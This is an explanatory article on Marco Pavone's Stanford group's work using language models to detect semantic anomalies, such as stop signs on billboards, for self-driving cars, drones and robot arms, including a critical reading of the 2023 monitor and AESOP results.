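# Marco Pavone's work on semantic anomaly detection for robots with large language models

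## What is a semantic anomaly, and why do ordinary monitors miss it?

Semantic anomaly detection means noticing, while a robot operates, that the scene in front of it could mislead it even though every part of the robot works. The term in this sense comes from Stanford University's Autonomous Systems Laboratory, which Marco Pavone directs. In 2023, Pavone's group proposed using a large language model for this task. Such a model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions in writing. In 2024, the group built AESOP, a version fast enough for a flying drone. Much of the work concerns self-driving cars, and the group cites two incidents experienced by Tesla owners as motivation.

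In April 2021, Andy Weedman posted that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road that had no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses. It showed a stop sign next to a police officer who would have been twenty feet tall, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* described Weedman's video, in which the car, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, braked for the billboard from 35 miles per hour and stopped in its lane.

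In the other case, from June 2021, a Model 3 was travelling at about 80 miles per hour when its dashboard display began to show traffic lights streaming out of the truck ahead and over the car. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* explained that the truck was carrying three traffic lights, which were switched off. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the group's idea, describes this as a case of Autopilot disengaging. The article it cites, Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, mentions no disengagement and says the car never seemed to try to stop. The truck case is therefore good evidence that the software misread a scene, but the billboard case is better evidence that such a misreading can make a car act dangerously.

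In both cases the object detector, which finds and labels things in the camera image, was arguably right, since there was a picture of a stop sign and there were traffic lights. Jalopnik's writer called it impressive that the car could pick out the sign on an unlighted billboard. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that common driving datasets, such as BDD100K, do not distinguish working traffic lights from lights that a driver should disregard, so a detector trained on them is working correctly when it finds a light on a truck. By contrast, the detector was wrong in a third Tesla story, from Levin's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, in which the car mistook a low yellow moon for a yellow traffic light.

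The 2023 paper uses "semantic anomaly" only for cases like the billboard. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which a system was trained or has been shown to work well. A semantic anomaly is OOD for the system as a whole, but it arises from an unusual, "tricky" combination of things that are each in-distribution. Stop signs and billboards are both common in the data, for example, but a stop sign on a billboard is rare. According to the paper, these anomalies are difficult because they arise from combinations. A hundred kinds of object make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, even before considering whether one thing is on, behind or inside another, so no engineer will list all the misleading combinations in advance.

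### Component failure and system failure

This definition rests on a distinction from an earlier position paper by the same laboratory, *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022). In it, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed, precise account of what makes data out-of-distribution (OOD), and they use two. The first is distributional shift, in which the training data come from a distribution P_train and the data in use come from a different P_test, as when a drone's vision model learns from daytime pictures and then flies at night. The second, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns whether a particular trained model should be trusted on a particular input. The model may not be trustworthy on some inputs even when P_test equals P_train, because a finite training set will contain few examples of anything rare.

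Both accounts consider a model in isolation, but a robot is usually a chain of components in which perception feeds prediction, prediction feeds planning, and planning feeds control. The 2022 paper argues for judging the whole chain. Its running example is a delivery drone whose detector misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed. That failure has no consequences, but if the same detector misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. The paper therefore treats knowing how far to trust the detector as a first step that is not enough to monitor the robot.

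An alarm that goes off when the detector errs will miss the billboard, because the system fails there even though no component does. The distant bird is the opposite case, since a component fails but the system still works.

Whether a failure belongs to a component or to the whole system depends on what the designers asked each part to do. If Tesla's engineers had asked their detector to find "stop signs that apply to this car", the billboard would count as an ordinary detection error. But defining the task that way wouldn't have solved the problem, because the designers would still have had to think of billboards, trucks, and every other such case beforehand.

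The definition is also hard to apply to some of the group's own experiments. Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt both Tesla cases in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic three-dimensional towns and roads, and added a class of "strange objects": an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train in the lane next to the car. It is unclear whether an elephant on the road is an odd combination of familiar things or just an unfamiliar thing.

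Whether the elephant counts as a familiar object depends on what it is compared with. The car's object detector learned from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes elephants, so by that standard the animal is familiar and only its location is odd. Compared with recordings of ordinary driving, an elephant is a new object, and any test for novelty ought to catch it. Elhafsi and colleagues also concede that their simulated strange objects look "quite cartoonesque" next to real photographs, so a monitor could flag the elephant for its texture. It is also unclear whether the elephant is tricky for the simulated car, whose planner follows a route and obeys stop signs and traffic lights. Elhafsi and colleagues report that all their edge cases made the car stop somewhere unsafe, but they do not explain how an elephant in the next lane would cause that. The strange objects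 are best treated as a mixed class, and catching them is weaker evidence of reasoning about context than catching the billboards.

Other researchers use the term differently. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, by Ahmed and Courville (2019), the standard test is to train a classifier on all but one class of object and see whether it marks the missing class as anomalous. In that usage the unknown elephant is the central case, while the stop sign on the billboard hardly counts. Pavone's group has also loosened its own vocabulary. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, the paper by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) that presents AESOP, describes "semantic failure modes", such as a drone landing competently on a pad covered in burning debris. It defines an anomaly as any departure from nominal conditions, the ordinary ones in which the robot is known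 to work, so an anomaly in this sense may be harmless.

### What ordinary monitors measure

A runtime monitor checks a robot during operation and warns when the robot is likely to fail. The 2023 paper compares its proposal with three established kinds of monitor, each of which reduces an image to a single number.

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents SCOD, a method that can be added to a trained network to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. The training data determine some combinations of the network's weights closely and others only loosely. SCOD's score is high when small changes to the loosely determined combinations would change the network's output for a given image.

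The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's embedding lies from the embeddings of ordinary images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. If z is the new image's embedding, μ the average embedding of ordinary images and Σ their covariance (a record of how they spread), the squared distance is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). A deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. Elhafsi and colleagues fitted a mixture of distributions, each with its own average and covariance, to images from uneventful simulated drives.

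An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Training makes it accurate at rebuilding images similar to the ones it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike them. The group used an autoencoder only in its experiments with a robot arm.

All three monitors can miss the stop sign on the billboard. The printed sign is red, octagonal and clear, so the detector labels it a stop sign with little uncertainty, and SCOD's score stays low. The whole image shows a road, some sky and a billboard, so its embedding may well fall among those of other road images. An autoencoder trained on signs and billboards can reconstruct both with little error. The anomaly is in the relation between the two objects, and the three scores reflect such relations only by accident.

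These monitors sometimes catch a semantic anomaly by accident. In the simulator, SCOD flagged some of the trucks carrying traffic lights, but the researchers noticed that the car's detector often missed the truck itself, a Tesla Cybertruck, which is the kind of perception error SCOD is designed to detect. The argument is about what these monitors are built to detect, and it doesn't show that they will always miss semantic anomalies. SCOD's designers had already suggested fitting its uncertainty estimate to the robot's control task as future work.

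Each score needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, and a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies. The true positive rate is the share of real anomalies that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary observations that it flags wrongly. For SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance, Elhafsi and colleagues set the threshold at a level that 95% of observations from nominal drives stay below, which fixes the false positive rate on those drives at about 5%. At that rate, a monitor that checks the road twice a second, as theirs did, would raise about 360 false alarms in an hour of 7,200 checks, though in practice they would come in clusters. A common summary figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of ordinary observations correctly left alone), so a monitor that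 never raises an alarm scores 50%.

### The case for a language model

The usual remedy for an edge case is to wait for it to happen, gather or simulate examples, and retrain. Jalopnik's articles on the two Teslas show the weakness of this approach. A patch for the truck would probably work until a different-looking truck came along, and a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one. Elhafsi and colleagues add that letting the failure happen first is unacceptable in safety-critical work. Semantic anomalies are also too rare to yield many examples.

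Pavone and his colleagues propose using a language model instead. They argue that people spot semantic anomalies easily, and that language models have absorbed an enormous amount of what people have written about the world. By 2023 these models had also done well on tests of reasoning, particularly under chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A language model given a scene description, a text list of the objects in view with their context, should therefore recognise an odd combination without having learned from the robot's past failures.

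The argument is the work of a group. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Amine Elhafsi started the project, developed the method and ran the experiments; Rohan Sinha prepared the CARLA driving software and analysed data; and Christopher Agia built the autoencoder comparison. Elhafsi, Sinha and Edward Schmerling wrote the manuscript. Pavone was the primary advisor, and Issa Nesnas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also advised. NASA and the Toyota Research Institute funded both this work and the 2024 paper. On the 2024 paper, Pavone and Schmerling also list the chip maker NVIDIA as an affiliation.

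Pavone made a similar argument, without naming the paper, in an interview for Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of autonomous vehicles*. He said that people can learn to drive in a few hours because they bring "a lifetime of experiences" to the task. Foundation models, the large pretrained networks that include language models, draw something comparable from the internet. He suggested that the internet may contain something similar to a corner case that no car has met on the road, "maybe not related" to driving at all but close enough to reason from. In the abstract of a talk, in *Building Trust in AI for Autonomous Vehicles*, he also presented the monitoring work as his group's and promised tools for run-time monitoring "with an emphasis on detecting semantic anomalies" using language models.

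The premise about people is hard to dispute for the two Tesla cases. The inference that a model's wide reading gives it good judgement about roads is a guess, and Pavone and his coauthors present it as one, saying they "intuitively expect" it to hold before they test it. Their claim to need no examples of failure needs qualifying, because their instructions to the model for the driving tests include a worked example of an anomaly. They invented the example, so no car had to fail first, but it still shows the model what sort of thing to look for.

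That invented example also shows a gap between the first step and the conclusion. It describes a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which the instructions classify as an anomaly because the car may mistake the balloon for a green light. A human driver would see nothing unusual in a balloon. To flag it, the model must judge what this particular car might get wrong, but the 2023 monitor has no access to the car's internal workings.

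## How did the 2023 monitor work, and how well did it do?

The 2023 monitor converted each camera image into a short text and had a language model judge whether anything in that text could mislead the robot. Elhafsi and colleagues tested it on a simulated car and, in an altered form, on a simulated robot arm. In the car tests, it caught nearly all the anomalies but raised a great many false alarms. In the arm tests, its judgments mostly agreed with human intuition, but its warnings did not predict when the robot would fail.

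### From camera image to verdict

The monitor took an image twice a second from the simulated car's single forward-facing camera. It passed each image first to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector, which searches for whatever its users describe in words instead of a fixed set of classes. The researchers had to supply the words, so they listed objects ranging from types of vehicle to scenery and paired them with phrases such as "near the road" and "on the bridge". The phrases that OWL-ViT matched to something in the image became the scene description.

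This step weakens the claim that the monitor works without anyone foreseeing the misleading combinations. Pairing objects with phrases produces many combinations automatically, but the language model cannot receive a combination that the vocabulary does not cover. OWL-ViT's possible labels included "image of a stop sign on a billboard", so whoever wrote the vocabulary had already done part of the work of spotting that anomaly.

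The scene description then went into a fixed template. This opens with a job description, written in the first person, for the fault monitor of an autonomous vehicle, who must find anything that could make the car act unsafely, unpredictably or against traffic rules. A worked example follows, in which the car sees a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car on the road and the pedestrian with the bright green balloon. The example answers four questions about each of them:

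1. Is this common to see while driving?
2. Can it influence the vehicle's behavior?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe maneuvers?

In the example, the cyclist and the car count as normal. The balloon passes the first question, since pedestrians carry all sorts of things, but it fails the other three because it looks like a green light, so the whole scene counts as an anomaly. The real scene description follows the example, and the language model continues the text in the same pattern, object by object, until it reaches a verdict.

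The monitor used text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI released in 2022 and has since shut down, so nobody can now rerun the monitor as the group built it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown date as 4 January 2024 and the scheduled shutdown date for the recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, as 28 September 2026.

### The driving test

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 driving episodes by hand and spread them over all of CARLA's public maps. Twenty were ordinary encounters, half with stop signs and half with traffic lights. In 16 others the car passed a billboard or poster showing a stop sign, in 18 it met a truck carrying a traffic light, and in 15 it met one of the strange objects. The car got the locations of the ordinary signs and lights from the simulator and those of any others from an object detector, so a printed stop sign could make it stop. The episodes contained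 50 anomalies and 1,585 observations with no anomaly in view.

| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarm rate, all episodes | False alarm rate, nominal episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Language model, perfect scene descriptions | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| SCOD | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The language model caught 46 of the 50 anomalies, missing three trucks and one billboard. But its false alarm rate was 0.22, which at two observations a second averages one false alarm every 2.3 seconds. At ordinary traffic lights the rate was 0.46, or nearly one false alarm a second. Braking for every false alarm would be far more dangerous than occasionally reacting to a billboard as if what it showed were real.

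Most of the false alarms came from errors by the object detector, OWL-ViT. It was trained on real photographs, and in the simulator it sometimes reported things that were not there. In particular, it tended to add "on a billboard" when there was no billboard, and it once described a real stop sign as a picture of one. The language model's alarms were reasonable given these wrong descriptions. When the researchers replaced OWL-ViT's output with perfect descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and the false alarm rate fell to 0.08, which is still about one false alarm every six seconds. The language model caused these remaining false alarms, roughly a third of the original number.

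Even then, the rate was still highest at ordinary traffic lights, at 0.15. Elhafsi and colleagues do not explain why. They found that the model tended to copy the reasoning in their worked example, whose only anomaly involves a false green light, and this may partly explain the higher rate.

The scoring makes the detection rate look better than it is. A single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection, but false alarms were counted per observation. This favours monitors that raise alarms often. For example, if an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, a monitor that ignored the camera and raised an alarm at random on 22% of observations would have a 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, chance of detecting it, the same as the language model's score.

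This doesn't show that the language model was guessing. The paper describes the anomalies only as visible for a short time, and five seconds is an assumption. Real false alarms also come in clusters, which would lower the figure. With perfect descriptions, the model caught every anomaly, which is much harder to explain by chance because random alarms on 8% of observations would catch only about 57% of them.

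The thresholds also favour the language model. The 5% limit on false alarms in nominal episodes applied only to SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance, while the language model gave false alarms on about 32% of observations in those episodes. (The paper's table gives 0.37, but that does not fit the true negative rate of 0.68 in the same column, and the figures for stop signs and traffic lights also combine to 0.32.) The two older monitors would have caught more anomalies with looser thresholds. The Mahalanobis distance's false alarm rate rose to 0.37 in the anomalous episodes, which brought its overall rate to 0.21, close to the language model's 0.22. It still caught only about half as many anomalies, so the language model's advantage over it looks real. SCOD's overall rate was 0.07, so it is unclear how much of the gap between it and the language model comes from the threshold.

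Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether the monitors could detect the object detector's mistakes, and here SCOD did far better. They used only nominal episodes and loosened the thresholds of the two older monitors to allow roughly 50% false alarms. SCOD then caught 80% of the mistakes, with a false alarm rate of 46%. The language model caught 9%, with a false alarm rate of 42%. It had little chance of doing well because its scene description came from OWL-ViT and didn't include the output of the car's own detector. The Mahalanobis distance caught 39%, with a false alarm rate of 55%. That is worse than flagging images at random, though the paper credits it with "some capacity" for this task.

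The group's conclusion that the monitors complement each other is reasonable, but running them side by side would add their false alarms together. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) instead propose acting only after several alarms in a row. Their monitor uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and runs once or twice a second. On clips from British hazard perception tests, it caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 ordinary stretches of video, so false alarms were still a problem with newer technology. Waiting for consecutive alarms would suppress isolated mistakes, but it would also discard the lone alerts that counted as detections in the 2023 test.

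### The robot-arm test

The car followed rules that people could read, so they could predict what might confuse it. For the second experiment, the group chose a robot whose decisions are harder to trace. CLIPort is a neural network that learned by imitating demonstrations and turns camera images and a written command directly into robot arm movements. Its task was to put blocks of one color into bowls of another.

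The researchers simulated 250 episodes of each of three variants. The first had only blocks and bowls. The second added a neutral distractor, an object unlike either, such as a honey dipper. The third added a look-alike, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple, or a chocolate bar in a yellow wrapper when they were yellow. CLIPort's training on other tasks had included many of these objects, so they were familiar and only their presence in this task was confusing.

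The monitor also changed, with the simulator supplying the scene descriptions because ordinary detectors worked poorly on its graphics. The prompt contained instructions to describe each object's shape and color, compare them with those of the blocks and bowls, and flag any similarity "just in case". It included no worked examples, because the model's answers followed them too closely.

The language model flagged 86% of the look-alikes and 16% of the neutral distractors. An autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%. Human judgement, the standard of comparison, separated the two groups perfectly, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked the look-alikes to resemble the blocks and bowls and the neutral distractors not to. The model's mistakes often came from wording. It did not flag "a light brown fedora" next to an orange bowl because light brown and orange are different colors, although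 the two looked alike in the image.

This is good evidence that a language model can judge visual resemblance from a few words. Whether that helps the robot depends on whether the flagged episodes were the ones that went wrong. The paper gives the counts for the look-alike episodes:

| | Robot failed | Robot succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 103 | 52% |
| Not flagged | 23 | 11 | 68% |
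| All episodes | 136 | 114 | 54% |

The monitor's flags did not usefully predict whether an episode would fail. Flagged episodes failed slightly less often than average and unflagged ones more often, but 34 episodes are too few to conclude that a flag meant failure was less likely. Including the neutral distractors does not improve the prediction. Across all 500 episodes with a distractor, 51% of flagged episodes failed, compared with 49% of unflagged ones.

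On the project's web page, Elhafsi and colleagues state that the monitor "correctly warns of most failure modes". In the look-alike episodes, it flagged 83% of the failures but also 90% of the successes. In the paper, however, they acknowledge the high number of false positives and attribute them to the robot's erratic behavior, such as reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table. CLIPort failed in about 30% of episodes with no distractor, 46% with a neutral one and 54% with a look-alike, so most of the extra failures came from adding any object to the table, whatever it looked like. The autoencoder did no better on the look-alikes, where 55% of the episodes it flagged were failures.

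The explanation is fair, but it narrows the monitor's use, because a language model can at best predict failures that have a reason a person would recognise. Many of CLIPort's failures had no such reason.

### Limits of a text description

The fedora example shows how heavily the monitor depends on the few words that reach the language model. In the driving test, the model raised an alarm over a "house on the sidewalk" because it took the phrase to mean that a house was standing on the sidewalk and obstructing the road. Elhafsi and colleagues suggested giving the model the image itself, which vision-language models were just starting to make possible.

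A test of the text-based method on real failures showed the same dependence. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected dashboard pictures of 12 cases in which autonomous vehicles had reportedly failed, including a truck carrying traffic lights and another with stop signs printed on its rear. They passed the pictures through OWL-ViT and gave the descriptions to four open models from 2023 and 2024. The models' stated confidence that a scene was anomalous ranged from 14% to 95% for the printed stop signs and from 18% to 85% for the traffic lights. One model, Mixtral, classified all 12 scenes as anomalies but gave a confidence of only 5% for two of them.

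The test is weak evidence that the monitor can detect anomalies, however, because the researchers had included descriptions of the anomalies among the phrases that the object detector, OWL-ViT, searched for. One was "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", and the anomalous phrases had a separate confidence threshold. Once OWL-ViT reported such a phrase, the language model had little left to work out. Loukas and colleagues also report no results for ordinary scenes, so there is no false alarm rate, and a program that always answered "anomaly" would have scored 12 out of 12.

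Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich provide better evidence on how text compares with images. In *SAVANT*, they criticise the earlier detectors for ignoring the image and relying on simplified simulations. In their method, a vision-language model first describes a real driving image in four layers (the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment), then judges the scene using both the descriptions and the image. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging from the descriptions alone caught 92% of anomalies, with a false alarm rate of about 38% (calculated from the reported accuracy on a balanced test set). When the image was added, detection was 90% and false alarms fell to about 20%. The same Gemini model had drafted the labels for these images before two people corrected them, which may have inflated its scores, but this should affect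 both versions. The comparison supports Elhafsi and colleagues' suspicion about relying on words alone.

### Limits of the prompt

Some of the 2023 errors came from the language model rather than the scene description it was given. The model once flagged "a building by the road" as a possible obstruction to the car's view, though it accepted the same phrase in other scenes. It also classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". In both cases, the verdict flipped when the researchers changed the order of the objects in the prompt.

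The worked example also had a drawback, as the model's justifications often repeated the example's reasoning about the cyclist, the car and the balloon and added little. Without examples, the model's answers were more inventive but less relevant and less reliable. Elhafsi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off they could manage only by adjusting the prompt, and they expected better models to ease it.

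Better models did not remove the need for careful prompting. Brusnicki and colleagues asked 32 vision-language models a bare yes-or-no question about whether a scene was anomalous. GPT-5 caught 77% of anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 38%. These models date from 2025, so the scores are already dated, but all three were much stronger than text-davinci-003. The layered method raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62% to 90%, but required five queries for every image. It helped small models much less. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL went from 48% to 53%, and reached 91% only after the researchers trained it on about 4,000 labelled images from the same collection as the test images. The need for this training is awkward for the original proposal, which was attractive because it needed no collection of past anomalies.

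Elhafsi and colleagues admit that their examples describe a robot's abilities only indirectly and incompletely, and that somebody must rewrite them for each system and whenever it improves. They suggest training the model on data from the robot or giving it the robot's states and actions as input.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) took up the idea of using the car's actions. From the early part of a video, a vision-language model predicts what the car should do, and the monitor compares this with what the car did. For example, braking for a stop sign on a billboard counts as an anomaly, but driving past it does not. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of anomalies with 12% false alarms. When the same model judged the video in a single step, it caught 54% with 7% false alarms. In a variant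 of the test, the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. It cannot give advance warning, because it compares the prediction with a movement the car has already made.

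## How can a language model raise the alarm in time?

In 2024, a language model that reasoned carefully was far too slow to serve as an alarm. When Sinha and colleagues timed the parts of AESOP, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer a query over the internet. A car travels about 295 metres in that time at 35 miles per hour, the speed at which Weedman's Tesla began braking for the billboard. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds, during which the car would travel nearly 50 metres.

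Much of the delay comes from generating the answer, because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to run its network again for each one. Chain-of-thought prompting improves an answer by making it longer, which adds to the delay. An embedding takes a single run over the input, which a small model can do on the robot itself. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact NVIDIA computer for robots, the object detector OWL-ViT took 0.025 seconds and MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, took 0.028. Together they took 0.053 seconds, about 1/356 of GPT-4's time, and the same car would move less than a metre while they ran.

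### Unusual or dangerous?

AESOP therefore splits the 2023 monitor's judgment into two steps. A fast detector checks whether the current scene is unlike the robot's record of ordinary operation. If it is, a slow reasoner, a language model that writes out its answer, decides whether the difference matters. The robot then either carries on or takes one of several escape routes that its planner has kept open.

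This is why AESOP uses the word "anomaly" more loosely than the 2023 paper did. For the 2023 monitor, an alarm about a harmless oddity was a mistake. AESOP's fast detector is supposed to flag such oddities, and the slow reasoner is supposed to dismiss them. In one drone test, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model let the landing go ahead. On their project page, Sinha and colleagues warn that embedding detectors "do not directly predict failure".

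Unlike the 2023 monitor, this arrangement needs a collection of observations from times when the robot worked safely. These are much easier to gather than examples of failures, but someone has to check that they are ordinary. If the collection included a misleading billboard, the detector would treat it as familiar.

The fast detector also limits which dangers the slow reasoner can catch. A danger that resembles past experience raises no alarm, so the language model never assesses it. If the detector caught 90% of dangers and the reasoner correctly judged 90% of those, together they would catch only 81%.

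### Comparing a scene with the record

Before the robot sets out, AESOP turns each ordinary observation into text. A template describes the robot, its task and the monitor's job, and lists the objects in view. The embedding model converts the whole text into one vector. In early trials, embedding only an object's name did not work, because the name did not convey how the object related to the robot or to other things in the scene.

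During operation, the detector embeds the current scene in the same way and looks for the most similar vector in the record. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If e is the new embedding and e₁, …, e_N are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

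The minus sign makes a higher score mean a stranger scene. A perfect match scores −1.

The detector then needs a threshold. For each stored embedding, it computes the score against all the others, leaving out the embedding itself, which would otherwise match perfectly. The threshold τ is the smallest value q for which

(number of stored embeddings with a leave-one-out score ≤ q) / N ≥ α.

With α = 0.95, at least 95% of past observations score at or below the threshold τ. The detector raises an alarm when the score s(e) exceeds τ.

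Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the record holds three scenes, A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The similarities are 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.96 between B and C. Scoring each scene against the other two gives −0.8 for A and −0.96 for both B and C. With only three scenes, the threshold has to cover all of them to reach 95%, so τ = −0.8. A new scene at (0.96, 0.28) has a similarity of 0.96 to A, so it scores −0.96 and passes as ordinary. Another at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.28 to its nearest neighbour, C, so it scores −0.28 and sets off the alarm.

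In most of their experiments, Sinha and colleagues used the five nearest neighbours instead of one. The choice of score made little difference when the record was large. With a small record, the single nearest neighbour and the Mahalanobis distance usually did worse.

As with the older monitors, a detector with a 95% threshold flags about 5% of ordinary observations. At ten observations a second, a rate the group considers comfortable for AESOP, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and each one would start the slow reasoner. If the false alarms were independent, a robot using GPT-3.5 Turbo would spend about 60% of an uneventful trip waiting for answers, and one using GPT-4 about 90%. In practice, false alarms would bunch together and take up less of the trip, but the threshold still looks too low for continuous use.

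For the real drone, the group instead set the threshold to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in a calibration set that included unfamiliar objects. This requires examples of anomalies, though not of accidents. Sinha and colleagues also suggest letting the detector learn from the slow reasoner's dismissals, so that the same harmless object does not keep triggering false alarms. They left this to future work.

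### Tests on written scenes

The group first tested both stages without any images, on three sets of short written scenes:

- A warehouse robot sorts objects on a conveyor belt, where an anomaly might be a leaking bleach bottle (1,551 scenes).
- A self-driving taxi meets things such as a blank speed limit sign or a traffic light on a truck (840 scenes).
- An air taxi flies towards a building or lands on it, and may find the rooftop on fire (18,400 scenes).

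The air taxi was the hardest case because its anomalies were closest to ordinary scenes. For example, a flying bird counted as nominal, but a swarming flock of birds counted as anomalous. When the record held a random 80% of the nominal scenes, MPNet classified 93% of air-taxi scenes correctly. A much larger embedding model based on Mistral, with seven billion parameters, reached 94%. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when it answered immediately and 86% with chain-of-thought. OpenAI's Ada 002, also an embedding model, reached 85%, slightly below GPT-4 with chain-of-thought.

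The comparison favored the embedding models. The researchers decided which things were nominal, and the embedding models could consult a record that covered nearly all of them, while GPT-4 had to guess where the line lay between a bird and a flock. Sinha and colleagues argue that a robot's whole experience would not fit into GPT-4's prompt, but the detector uses only the five nearest examples, which would have fit easily. The result shows that a record of ordinary experience is valuable, but not that embeddings use it better than a generative model would.

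The record's variety mattered more than its size. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off as the researchers added randomly chosen scenes, since many of these showed things already in the record. It kept rising steadily as they added new objects or new combinations of objects. This suggests that a car company would gain less from another thousand hours on the same motorway than from a few hours somewhere new.

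The slow reasoner had to decide whether an anomaly required intervention. In the air-taxi scenes, a fighter jet required it, but a plane on a known flight path did not.

| Slow reasoner | Accuracy | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
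| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Llama 2, the only model here small enough to run on a robot, did little better than chance. All of these models date from 2022 to 2024, and small models have improved a great deal since, so the lasting finding is that reasoning before answering helps. Sinha and colleagues credit chain-of-thought with reducing false positives. It did so for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4's false positives rose slightly, and it improved by catching more of the real dangers.

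The most accurate reasoner, GPT-4, was also the slowest. For the real drone, the group used GPT-3.5 Turbo with chain-of-thought. It answered about six times as fast as GPT-4, but its accuracy in the air-taxi test was 0.77. That test scored only the decision to intervene, not whether the model chose a sensible escape route.

### The simulated car again

The group then reused the CARLA scenes from 2023, keeping the billboards and trucks but dropping the strange objects. Every anomaly in these scenes requires intervention, so the two meanings of "anomaly" coincide.

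| Monitor | Input | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 monitor | Raw detections | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | Raw detections | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| MPNet | Corrected detections | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | Corrected detections | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4V, chain-of-thought | Images | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | Images | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

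GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and CLIP is a model that turns images directly into embeddings. The input column is the important one because, for MPNet and Mistral, the researchers had removed OWL-ViT's false detections and added the anomaly wherever OWL-ViT had missed it. They acknowledge that nobody could make such corrections on a working robot. Without the corrections, the most accurate text-embedding model scored 0.70, compared with 0.94 for Mistral with them.

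The table's row for the 2023 monitor repeats the results Elhafsi and colleagues reported with the strange objects left out. The monitor detected 31 of 35 anomalies and raised false alarms on about 26% of ordinary observations. It read OWL-ViT's raw output and, according to the paper's description of its set-up, GPT-4 did too. Mistral had better information, so the table can't show that its embeddings beat generative reasoning.

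Elhafsi and colleagues had also tested their monitor with perfect descriptions. On the same scenes, it caught all 35 anomalies and raised false alarms on about 8% of observations, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.96, compared with Mistral's 0.95. But the two scores may not be directly comparable. In the 2023 test, one alarm was enough to count an anomaly as caught. Sinha and colleagues do not explain how they scored their detectors, but their analysis of accuracy by the number of objects in each observation suggests that they scored every observation separately, which is a harder test. The older monitor may therefore not have been as good as Mistral, but much of the gap between 0.82 and 0.95 may still come from the corrected descriptions.

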